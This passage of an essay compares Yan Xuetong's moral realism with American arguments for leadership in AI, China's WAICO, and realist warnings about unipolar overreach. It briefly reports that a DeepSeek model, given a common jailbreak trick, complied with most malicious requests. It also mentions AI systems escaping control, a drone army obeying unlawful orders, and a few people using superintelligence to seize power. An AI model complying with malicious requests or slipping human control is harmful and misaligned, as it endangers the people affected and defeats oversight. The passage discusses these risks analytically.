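In *Ancient Chinese Thought, Modern Chinese Power* (2011), Yan translated Xunzi's three terms as "humane authority", "hegemony" and "tyranny", and used them to compare modern powers. As Kallio reports, he scored each type's hard power (military and economic) and soft power (political and cultural) from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two. Humane authority always scores 3 for soft power, so its total ranges from 3 to 9 depending on its hard power. A hegemon scores from 4 to 6, and a tyranny scores 3. A humane state with a weak army and economy therefore scores the same as a tyranny and lower than any hegemon. Yan thinks a leading state has to be both moral and strong.

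Yan (2019), in *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers*, tries to explain how a rising state overtakes a dominant one. Yan objects that theories of decline such as Gilpin's don't explain why one particular rival succeeds and others fail. His answer is that the successful rival has better political leaders, who are more able and willing to reform. He puts this in a formula:

comprehensive capability = (military + economic + cultural resources) × political capability

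Political capability, which Yan identifies mainly with leadership, multiplies a state's total resources because they achieve nothing until a government uses them. Suppose a dominant state has resources of 100 but its leaders use only 50% of them, so its capability is 50. A rising state with resources of 60 whose leaders use 90% of them has a capability of 54, which puts it ahead despite having fewer resources.

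The multiplier is hard to measure. Yan says that the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 because the efficiency of its leadership had fallen to zero, even though it still had stronger armed forces and a larger economy than most countries. But if the collapse is our only evidence that the leadership was worthless, the leadership can't explain the collapse. His evidence about the United States is better because it avoids this problem. He cites a 2017 Pew survey of 37 countries, in which a median of 22 percent of people trusted President Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, compared with 64 percent for Barack Obama in his last years in office. American resources had hardly changed in the meantime. But the survey measured public opinion, and governments can keep following a leader their voters distrust.

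Yan's other main concept is strategic credibility, which is other states' confidence that a leading state will keep its promises. He thinks a state earns this confidence mainly by protecting others, so he treats the number of its allies as a key sign of credibility. By this measure, he considers Bill Clinton's enlargement of NATO a success. Yan criticises his own government, which kept its policy of having no alliances after China became the second-largest economy in 2010. He writes that China's reluctance to protect even its neighbours has undermined its credibility.

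### Two questions and four types

In the 2019 book, Yan sorts international leaders into four types, one more than Xunzi had. The types depend on whether other states can trust a leader to keep its promises, and whether it acts on one consistent principle or applies a double standard.

| | Consistent principle | Double standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | Humane authority: the Western Zhou dynasty; Franklin Roosevelt's administration | Hegemony: Duke Huan of Qi; the American and Soviet governments in the Cold War |
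| **Untrustworthy** | Tyranny: the Qin dynasty; Nazi Germany | Anemocracy: King You of Zhou |

A humane authority obeys international norms, rewards states that obey them and punishes states that don't. A hegemon keeps its promises to its allies but treats everyone else by the law of the jungle. A tyranny is consistently ruthless toward both allies and rivals.

Yan uses "anemocracy", from the Greek word for wind, to describe a leading state that bullies weaker countries, gives way to tougher ones and so confuses everybody. His example is King You, who reigned from 781 to 771 BCE. In the traditional story, which many historians doubt, he lit the warning beacons to amuse his favourite concubine. His allies rushed to help and found no enemy, so they stayed at home when a real invasion came. Yan says some American scholars would put the first Trump administration in this category.

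The Soviet Union fits the table badly. Yan lists it as a hegemon, which by his definition is helpful to its allies. But elsewhere in the book he calls its leadership of the Warsaw Pact brutal and says it invaded its allies several times to change their governments. Hungary, which it invaded in 1956, had little reason to consider it trustworthy.

### Inequality without exemption

Yan thinks "benevolent hegemon" is a "sugar coating" that American writers invented to make hegemony sound better. In effect, he accepts that the world needs a dominant state but denies that a hegemon is good enough. The Diplomat (2019) describes his worldview as one in which steep hierarchies of power are inevitable. A humane authority needs a stronger economy and stronger armed forces than other states, because it has to reward and punish them.

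He objects to the double standard in hegemony. His example is that Western governments after the Cold War believed it was moral to support secessionists in authoritarian countries but not in democracies. He distinguishes this from hypocrisy, because hypocrites know they are doing wrong, while a government with a double standard often feels no guilt. That makes the fault harder to correct, and it resembles Carr's point that leaders of strong states sincerely confuse their own interests with everyone's.

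Yan wants major powers to follow the rules more strictly than other states do. He would let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons for now, provided that nuclear weapons don't spread. In return, those powers would commit to reducing their arsenals and guarantee the security of countries without nuclear weapons. This is unequal, but the strong have the heavier duties. Mark Carney complained that the strongest states in the old order exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them, and a state that did so would fail Yan's test too.

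His theory shares something with each of the main American ones. Like Ikenberry, he thinks a state's dominance lasts longer if others follow it willingly. But he expects a record of kept promises to persuade them, whereas Ikenberry relies on institutions that limit the leader. Like the neoconservatives, he relies on the leader's character. But he opposes going to war to spread a country's values, and he judges a government's character by its behavior, so he doesn't assume that a democracy has good character. Republican philosophers would object that states under a humane authority still depend on its will, because nothing in the theory gives them control over it.

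### The Chinese record

Imperial China often failed to practise the humane authority that Chinese tradition is said to favour. Qin unified China in 221 BCE by conquering its rivals, and Kallio writes that later dynasties kept Qin's severe laws and punishments while paying lip service to Confucian virtues. The Ming dynasty invaded Vietnam in 1406 and ruled it as a province for twenty years, until a rebellion drove the Chinese out. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Dzungar khanate, in what is now northern Xinjiang, and most of the Dzungar people died. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found that Ming strategists generally preferred to attack when they thought they were strong enough.

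Another political scientist, David Kang, has offered some evidence on the other side. He argued that Ming and Qing China seldom fought Korea, Japan or Vietnam over several centuries in which European states fought each other constantly. These neighbours accepted China's higher rank, at least formally, and mostly governed themselves. This arrangement is closer to what Xunzi had in mind, but it did not extend to the peoples of the northern and western frontiers, where China did much of its fighting.

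Yan replies that he never claimed China's emperors were generally humane. He says that humane authority has been rare throughout history, that his four types are idealized, and that most real governments mix two of them. His clearest example of tyranny is a Chinese dynasty, and his modern example of humane authority is an American president. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a list of Chinese wars refutes the theory, but it doesn't show that China is more likely than another country to become a humane authority.

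Yan cites Roosevelt's administration as an example of humane authority, crediting him with liberating countries that Germany and Japan had occupied and with helping to establish the United Nations. But Yan requires a humane authority to follow the same values at home and abroad, and in 1942 Roosevelt's government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. The United Nations he helped design also gave the strongest states a veto over any enforcement against themselves. If his administration still qualifies, the standard is less demanding than Yan's stated requirement suggests.

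### What keeps the leader humane

A more serious objection is that the theory has no mechanism to keep a humane leader humane. Kallio points out that Yan doesn't address where a state's morality comes from. Xunzi thought it came from the ruler's virtue, and he connected a ruler's conduct abroad with how he governed at home. Kallio writes that, in modern terms, the domestic counterpart of humane authority is a benevolent dictatorship, and he doubts that such a government could attract many followers today.

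Good advisers are one possible check on a ruler. Xunzi believed that a mediocre ruler could still do well by finding an able minister and listening to him, as Duke Huan listened to Guan Zhong. But the ruler chooses his ministers, and rulers who most need restraining prefer flatterers.

Yan relies more on self-interest. He argues that other states will support a humane leader for longer, so a government that wants its country to keep leading has a reason to behave well. In *Moral Realism on Interstate Leadership in Response to Critics* (2024), he argues that his critics blur the difference between leadership at home and leadership among states. A government can command its citizens, but no authority stands above states, so a leading state has to win followers, who can later desert it.

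This threat is weaker than it appears. Followers can desert only if they have somewhere else to go, and Yan's ideal world has only one leader. The incentive may also work too slowly, as Qin's history shows. Kallio retells a conversation in which Qin's prime minister boasted to Xunzi that his state had risen by doing whatever the circumstances called for. Xunzi warned him that this left Qin in constant danger of the other states uniting against it. The other states failed to stop Qin, which conquered them all within a few decades. Its empire lasted only fourteen years, which supports Xunzi's view that force alone doesn't endure, but it fell too late to help the states it had destroyed.

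### Whether Yan reads the classics fairly

Some scholars think Yan takes from Xunzi only what suits a realist. Feng Zhang, who suggested the name "moral realism", argues in *The Conception of Morality in Moral Realism* (2024) that Yan treats morality as a tool. Zhang says Yan judges a policy's morality by how well it serves the nation's interests and capabilities, and leaves out justice and care for others. Zhang adds that Xunzi understood morality as both duties and virtues, and that Yan seems unaware of this.

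The table of four types supports part of Zhang's criticism. Xunzi distinguished the king from the hegemon by justice, but Yan distinguishes them by consistency with international norms. The two criteria agree only when the norms are just. In the nineteenth century, European governments generally accepted colonial conquest, so a power that kept its treaties with other Europeans and conquered Africans by the accepted rules might have counted as consistent. Yan would answer that he defines morality at a universal level rather than by any one nation's values. That would exclude colonial conquest, but the distinction would then depend on universal morality rather than on consistency. Somebody has to decide what universal morality requires, and a dominant state will probably want to do so itself.

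In *Ancient Chinese power, modern Chinese thought*, Linsay Cunningham-Cross and William Callahan object to translating *wang* as "humane authority". They prefer the literal "kingly way" because they think Yan is describing a world order led by China's political elite. They also argue that he was writing both to advise China's leaders and to reassure the West. If so, he had a reason to choose the gentler term.

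Xunzi's book can be read in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the librarian Liu Xiang compiled it about two centuries after Xunzi's time from 322 bundles of bamboo strips, of which he discarded 290 as duplicates. Scholars think most of the essays are genuine, but Xunzi didn't arrange them, so we shouldn't expect the book to contain a finished theory of international relations. Yan's theory can be right even if he misread Xunzi, but it can't rest on Xunzi's authority.

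### "Never seek hegemony"

China's government claims more for China than Yan does. In 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations that China would never seek hegemony, and that if it ever became a bully, the people of the world should oppose and overthrow it. Xi Jinping repeated the promise at the Communist Party's congress in 2022 and said it would hold whatever stage of development China reached.

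The Chinese government's policy differs from Yan's theory. The Global Governance Initiative, which Beijing announced in September 2025, calls for the sovereign equality of states, while Yan thinks some states have to rank above others. He also wants China to form alliances, which the government refuses to do. In 2019 he wrote that China was unlikely to become a humane authority soon, partly because its government pursued different values at home and abroad. He placed his hopes in leaders from the millennial generation, whom he thought more open to the world. By 2022 he was publicly criticising Chinese people born after 2000 for looking down on other countries.

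Kallio finds little to criticise in the text of the 2025 initiative except its lack of concrete proposals. He worries that China might adopt the language of humane authority while still using a hegemon's methods.

### A world organisation for AI

China has done more to act on its rhetoric in AI than in any other area. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and said that AI should become an international public good. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will be based, as Gokce (2026) reports in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also names Brazil as a founder.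 The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI beneficial, safe and fair.

WAICO's membership had grown to 38 by November, when China became the first country to ratify the agreement. WAICO was then still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. There is no evidence yet that WAICO has given any country computing power or a model it would otherwise have lacked.

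Beijing uses "public good" more loosely than economists do, to mean roughly something China offers the world that benefits everyone. An AI model that anyone can download comes close to the economists' definition. Chips, data centres and training courses don't, so an organisation that shares them among its members supplies a club good, though a generous one if any country may join.

WAICO's appeal to poorer countries is easy to understand. At the opening of the Shanghai conference, Xi called it a response to the Global South, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). But no member of the G7 or the European Union has signed, and The Business Times' *Waico* reports that the West tends to see the organisation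 as a show. The United States and China are holding separate talks on AI.

A state can join WAICO without accepting Chinese leadership. Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, distinguish being ahead in a technology from leading other states in it. They give the example of Usain Bolt, who was the fastest sprinter but whose rivals did not regard him as their leader. A country that buys Chinese equipment may only want a good price, and several countries have banned Huawei's equipment even though it is good value. On Fang and Zhang's account, China leads in AI only if other states accept the rules and standards it promotes.

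### How other states judge China

China has persuaded more than a hundred governments, mostly in the Global South, to endorse its principle that Taiwan is part of China. Kallio leaves open whether they did so out of respect or because of China's economic power. Praise from governments is hard to interpret for the same reason. Kazakhstan's president welcomed China's leadership in founding WAICO, but his country shares a long border with China and sells it oil and gas.

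Yan's standards are a fair way to judge China's conduct, since they come from a Chinese scholar who wants his country to succeed. China does poorly at avoiding double standards. Xi has criticised restrictions on exports of advanced chips, and La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* quotes him telling the Shanghai conference that AI should be a "symphony" of international cooperation. But in 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. Beijing can correctly reply that the United States restricted exports first, but retaliation is how Yan would expect a hegemon to treat a rival. Yan also wanted the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals, and China is expanding its own, though it remains much smaller than the American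 one.

The South China Sea is a clearer example, because it involves a weaker neighbour and a treaty that China had ratified. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A tribunal ruled in 2016 that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis. The convention makes such rulings binding, but China called this one null and void and has continued to block Philippine boats. The Philippines, which had once made American forces leave Subic Bay, agreed in 2023 to let them use four more of its military sites.

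## How the argument is made for leadership in AI

American arguments for leading in AI usually start from the danger that China will lead instead. They differ on what the United States should do with a lead and what other countries should gain from it.

### Aschenbrenner: win first, then offer terms

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "we owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence", and he thought this preeminence would depend on who reached superintelligence first. He compared the likely advantage to the coalition's in the Gulf War of 1991, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He argued that if AI systems can do decades of weapons research in a few years, a country one to three years ahead in AI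 might have a similar advantage, even over a nuclear power.

Aschenbrenner bases his case on free societies' ability to correct their mistakes, rather than on Americans having better values. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. A dictator with superintelligence could command robotic police and soldiers who never disobey, so nobody could overthrow him.

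He also argues that a lead makes the technology safer. Developers may need to stop for perhaps six months at a critical point to make sure they can control a new system. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, as Aschenbrenner puts it, and still be eighteen months ahead, while a country two months ahead would be afraid to stop.

Aschenbrenner thinks hopes for an early treaty are "fanciful". The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating and building a few more. Cheating on an AI treaty could bring a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is enough. He therefore wants the United States to win first. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits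 of superintelligence if China accepted rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power, and American military power backed the arrangement.

The nuclear precedent supports his case less than he suggests. The United States was furthest ahead between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb, but the Soviet Union rejected its 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, the Baruch Plan. American and Soviet negotiators drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal. American pressure did stop South Korea's weapons programme in the 1970s, but South Korea, unlike China, depended on American protection.

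Of the older defenders of hegemony, Krauthammer is the closest to Aschenbrenner. He too wanted the United States to keep terrible weapons away from hostile states and thought no other country could. Like the neoconservatives, Aschenbrenner trusts America's political character to restrain it. He hopes the country will rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", but he proposes no way for other countries to make sure it does. Unlike the neoconservatives, he would have the United States promise to leave China's government alone, which Kristol and Kagan would hardly have done.

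Some of his forecasts have been more accurate than others. In 2024 he thought the best Chinese models were second-rate, and some of them copies of American ones, but he warned that China could catch up. Its best models now perform about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, puts the gap at only two to three months. He also saw a good chance that China would be making plenty of advanced chips within a few years, but so far it isn't.

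The two-year lead he hoped for doesn't exist. With a lead of six and a half months, a six-month pause would leave the United States about two weeks ahead.

### Amodei: a coalition that shares the benefits

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered a more generous version in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead by securing its own supply of chips and keeping the best ones from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries would do better to join than to compete. In Daily Maverick's (2024) summary, all of AI's promise will be for nothing if constitutional democracies do not prevail. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when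 the Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei called the strategy an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes it, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Amodei's proposal is the liberal case for hegemony, with allies, shared benefits and an open offer for opponents to join. But it leaves out what Ikenberry thought made such a bargain acceptable. Countries that join would get medicine and technology, but the proposal gives them no say over how the coalition uses its military superiority. Ikenberry's leader also accepts limits because it expects to decline one day, and a leader in Amodei's "eternal 1991" would not have that reason.

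*2028* (2026), a paper from Amodei's company, Anthropic, argues that the United States and its allies could and should lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to tighten controls on chip exports and stop Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic thinks that close competition pushes companies to skip safety tests and makes governments afraid to regulate. It reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

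These figures are a decent reason to worry about Chinese models, though they don't show that American companies would be more careful if they were further ahead. Anthropic would also profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but doesn't make the argument wrong.

Amodei has also become more worried about governments on his own side. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and so let a government entrench itself. His company, Anthropic, had already quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. The 2024 strategy assumed that democracies would stay democratic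 while holding overwhelming power. Amodei now treats keeping them democratic as a problem that needs new laws.

In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower progress at the most advanced AI companies. Washington and Beijing both rejected the idea, and the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. This was an early test of the claim that a leader will use part of its lead for safety. American companies were ahead, but the American government rejected a slowdown even when the head of one of those companies asked for it. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that he never expected anyone to use a lead as short as six months this way.

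### The White House: dominance for Americans

The official American case puts much less emphasis on benefits to the world. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), former Pentagon official Colin Kahl describes the plan's premise as the belief that whichever country dominates AI will reap overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. The plan promises these advantages to Americans. Other countries can buy American chips, models and software, which the administration wants to export as a package.

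David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that "every month counts" because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China". Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading "China, and all others". Since "all others" includes America's allies, Trump was claiming primacy.

The administration's actions have been less single-minded. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. A government convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it get there. In June 2026, he signed an order asking some companies to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before release, according to the editors' introduction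 to *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026).

The official case is therefore an argument from national interest, and it offers foreigners little beyond the chance to buy American products.

### Buchanan: build a lead and spend it

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI (not the philosopher Allen Buchanan), wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first (GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* connects several people, including him, with the chip export controls of October 2022. In *The Bitter Struggle*, Buchanan and Collins (2026) argue that democracies must win the contest but that how they win may matter most. They expect AI to force democracies to choose between security and liberty, and between speed and caution.

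Buchanan belongs with the liberals, since he worries about what winning could do to democratic principles. But his plan depends on a future American government choosing caution over speed, which will be hard for a government that has told voters for years that every month counts.

A pause may shrink the American lead less than Sacks's remark implies. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close partly by distilling American models and getting round the export controls. If so, an American pause would slow them down too. If the United States has a lead of six and a half months and pauses for four, and Chinese developers keep going at full speed, the lead falls to two and a half months. But if half of their progress comes from copying new American models, they advance by only two months, and the lead falls to four and a half. Computing power also matters, and 80,000 Hours estimates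 that the United States has about 16 times as much of it as China. The evidence that China depends on American technology supports export controls, but it also weakens the usual reason for refusing to slow down.

Advocates of an American lead also expect it to make China more cooperative. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if American AI is comfortably ahead. This is possible, because a country with no hope of winning loses less by accepting limits. But the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan when it was furthest behind, and it first agreed to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. It would be hard to persuade China's leaders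 to accept an agreement that kept their country in second place. Even so, China has agreed to AI safety talks with the United States while it is behind.

### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to the dangers of losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. They find Aschenbrenner's plan unclear at the crucial point. China would have to wait peacefully while the United States approached a decisive advantage, and then either accept American terms or be disarmed at a tolerable cost. The plan also depends on an American government that wants a safety regime, and they say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. This criticism is a little harsh, because the administration's Action Plan recommends research on controlling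 AI systems, though safety isn't its main purpose.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. China would then have good reason to attack or sabotage an American project before it succeeded. The Americans could avoid this in only three ways:

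- China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and the Americans would have no reason to race either.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so many chips and so much electricity.
- China might think it could still win, but that means a close race with no time to spare for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. The United States won't stay ahead for long if Chinese spies can steal the research, but stopping them gives China more reason to use force.

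Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's computer research. But they describe other ways a war could start. Governments might hand more military decisions to machines to save time in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side could believe it was stronger. And a race would raise tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

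The danger of losing control follows from the same premises. A system could overpower every other military only if it improved too fast for rivals to keep up, and that would leave its developers very little time to test whether they could control it. Even if they could control it, Katzke and Futerman add, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China. Those people could then set up a dictatorship in the United States, even though the race was meant to protect democracy from a foreign dictator.

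The two countries might still not cooperate. Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation to cheat would be too strong, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

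With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which is 2 here. If a government puts that value at 9, it should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will. At 12, racing is always better and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The value is low in Katzke and Futerman's example because they think even the winner would probably face a war, an uncontrolled AI or a collapse of its own democracy. Officials who doubt those dangers will assign a higher value and race.

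Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement would change that only if it brought the risk of Chinese cheating below 10 percent, so inspections matter more than goodwill. Rendall and colleagues doubt that any such limits would last, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. If they are right, an American lead might not last either.

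Their smaller proposal, that countries publish what they learn about safety, needs less trust. Each country has a reason to do so, because none gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The Manhattan Trap argument applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Most of it doesn't apply to someone who merely wants the United States to stay ahead in useful technology, as Katzke and Futerman accept. But that person can't also claim that the winner will be able to dominate the country in second place.

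### Whether there is one race

Kahl thinks it is misleading to call the competition a race because it has no single finish line. The United States has the best models and about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with around 10 percent for China. Chinese companies may still do better at spreading cheaper models around the world and putting AI into robots, factories and vehicles. Kahl expects each country to lead in some areas, which he calls an asymmetric form of bipolarity.

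If he is right, there will be no AI hegemon. Countries that need AI would have two suppliers to bargain with, much as Egypt had two possible lenders for the Aswan Dam. But Segal warns that if AI systems become able to improve themselves quickly, the gap between the two leaders and everyone else could grow too wide for middle powers to close. The two suppliers could then demand a lot from their customers.

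It is also unclear how much China is racing. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance comes "almost entirely" from people and companies associated with the United States. China could be hiding its plans, but if Americans act as if it were racing, they may persuade it to start.

Even Anthropic says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, though it considers model quality the most important part of the contest. The record so far favours Kahl, since being months ahead hasn't made the United States dominant. But Aschenbrenner's prediction is about what happens once AI systems do most AI research, so that record can't refute it.

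### What a worse rival proves

Nearly all these arguments for American leadership depend on the claim that Chinese dominance would be worse. Many people outside China would agree, and Aschenbrenner has good evidence for it in the Chinese government's censorship, surveillance and mass detention of Uyghurs. But like Kagan's comparison of possible superpowers, the claim can't show that American dominance would be good for other countries, or that one of the two countries must dominate. They could stay roughly level, agree on limits, or both lose control of what they build.

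A decision to race also changes only how likely these outcomes are. Suppose that if the United States races, there is a 15 percent chance of Chinese dominance and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning a great war or an AI that nobody controls. If it holds back, the chance of Chinese dominance rises to 25 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 10 percent. Either way, there is a 65 percent chance of something better, American dominance or a world with no dominant state, which we will assume are equally good. Racing then replaces a 10 percent risk of Chinese dominance with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is worse should favor holding back, however much they dislike the Chinese government.

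Aschenbrenner would reject these numbers because he thinks a large lead makes catastrophe less likely. This is his main disagreement with Rendall and colleagues. Who is right depends on whether the United States can get far enough ahead to slow down and whether it would then do so, not on facts about the Chinese government.

*Please Don't Win the AI Race* asks American readers to imagine that China is ahead. Few of them would feel safe even if Beijing promised not to interfere in American affairs and to share the benefits of its superintelligence. Chinese officials have similar reasons to doubt an American promise, and they can use the same argument about a worse rival to justify racing too.

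The two governments are still not equivalent. Aschenbrenner's point about correcting mistakes is a good reason to prefer a democracy if one country has to dominate. But American elections protect Americans better than anyone else, because voters are much more likely to remove a government that harms them than one that harms only foreigners.

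## Whether dominance without rivals leads to overreach

Many advocates of American leadership in AI hope for a lead so large that no rival can threaten it. Realists have long warned that such a position is dangerous even for a well-meaning country, because the country will overreach, taking on more than it can do well or afford. A state might overreach because its goals expand when nothing stops them, because its leaders' judgement worsens when nobody can tell them no, or because the cost of staying dominant exhausts it. Writers often treat these as one problem, but the remedies differ. A rival might contain a state's goals and a stronger legislature might improve its leaders' judgement, but neither would cover the cost of staying dominant.

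### Goals that expand when nothing stops them

Kenneth Waltz, an influential realist, thought that a country with a serious enemy has to use its strength where the enemy is. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argued that "in the absence of counterweights, a country's internal impulses prevail", so its policy depends on what its politicians, voters and industries happen to want. He thought this was as true of liberal countries as of others.

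Waltz's main example was the enlargement of NATO in the 1990s. He accepted that President Clinton wanted to help fragile new democracies, but thought they needed economic help more than military protection. He attributed enlargement mainly to pressure within the United States. Clinton promoted it in speeches in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, which have many voters of East European descent, and arms companies lobbied for it because new members would have to buy modern weapons. Waltz expected enlargement to strengthen anti-Western Russians and push Russia toward China, and he saw no logical stopping point west of Russia.

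Russia did move closer to China, and it invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022, so critics of enlargement feel vindicated. But Ukraine was outside NATO, and Russia has not invaded any member, so an Estonian could reasonably conclude that joining kept Estonia safe. Waltz himself noted that Lech Wałęsa and Václav Havel were clamouring for their countries to join. A state without rivals gets more requests for help and has more freedom to follow its own impulses, and it is hard to tell which of the two it is acting on.

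Waltz had also expected NATO to fade away after the Cold War. When it grew instead, he wrote that realists had underestimated "America's folly". This is a weak defence, because a theory is very hard to refute if its failed predictions can be put down to folly. His claim that policy becomes erratic without a threat is stronger. The United States did little about the war in Bosnia until Senator Bob Dole moved to make it an election issue. In Waltz's account, the United States then acted to preserve its leadership in Europe. An unchecked state may therefore do too little as well as too much, and the countries that depend on it can't predict which it will do.

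Robert Jervis was puzzled that the United States wanted to change a world order that suited it so well. Part of his answer was that a state's interests and fears grow with its power. A weak country has to live with a hostile dictator, but a country strong enough to remove him may start to see him as an intolerable threat, even though he is no more dangerous than before.

### Thirteen years of war out of twenty-two

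Nuno Monteiro tested whether a world with one great power is peaceful, as Wohlforth had argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*. Monteiro used the Correlates of War dataset, a standard catalogue that includes a war between states only if at least 1,000 soldiers died in battle. For each year from 1816, he counted the great powers and how many of them were at war. A "great-power year" is one great power in one year. He counted several great powers up to 1945, two during the Cold War and only the United States after 1989.

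| Period | Great-power years | Share spent at war | Wars involving a great power | Such wars per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | 791 | 18% | 33 | 0.25 |
| 1946–1989 | 88 | 16% | 3 | 0.07 |
| 1990–2011 | 22 | 59% | 4 | 0.18 |

The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, in four wars over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those 22 years make up less than a tenth of its history but more than a quarter of its time at war. The war in Afghanistan, which began as a response to an attack on the United States, accounts for 11 of the 13 years. Even without Afghanistan, the other three wars cover 10 of the 22 years.

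The last column, which divides Monteiro's count of wars by the length of each period, gives a different ranking. Before 1945 there were about six great powers at a time, so wars involving at least one of them began more often than they did after 1989, even though each great power spent less of its time fighting. Monteiro's percentages are the right measure of whether dominance makes a state more warlike, but the rate in the last column better shows how often great powers start or join wars anywhere. By that rate, the Cold War was the most peaceful of the three periods. Neither measure is very reliable, because the count includes only four wars since 1989.

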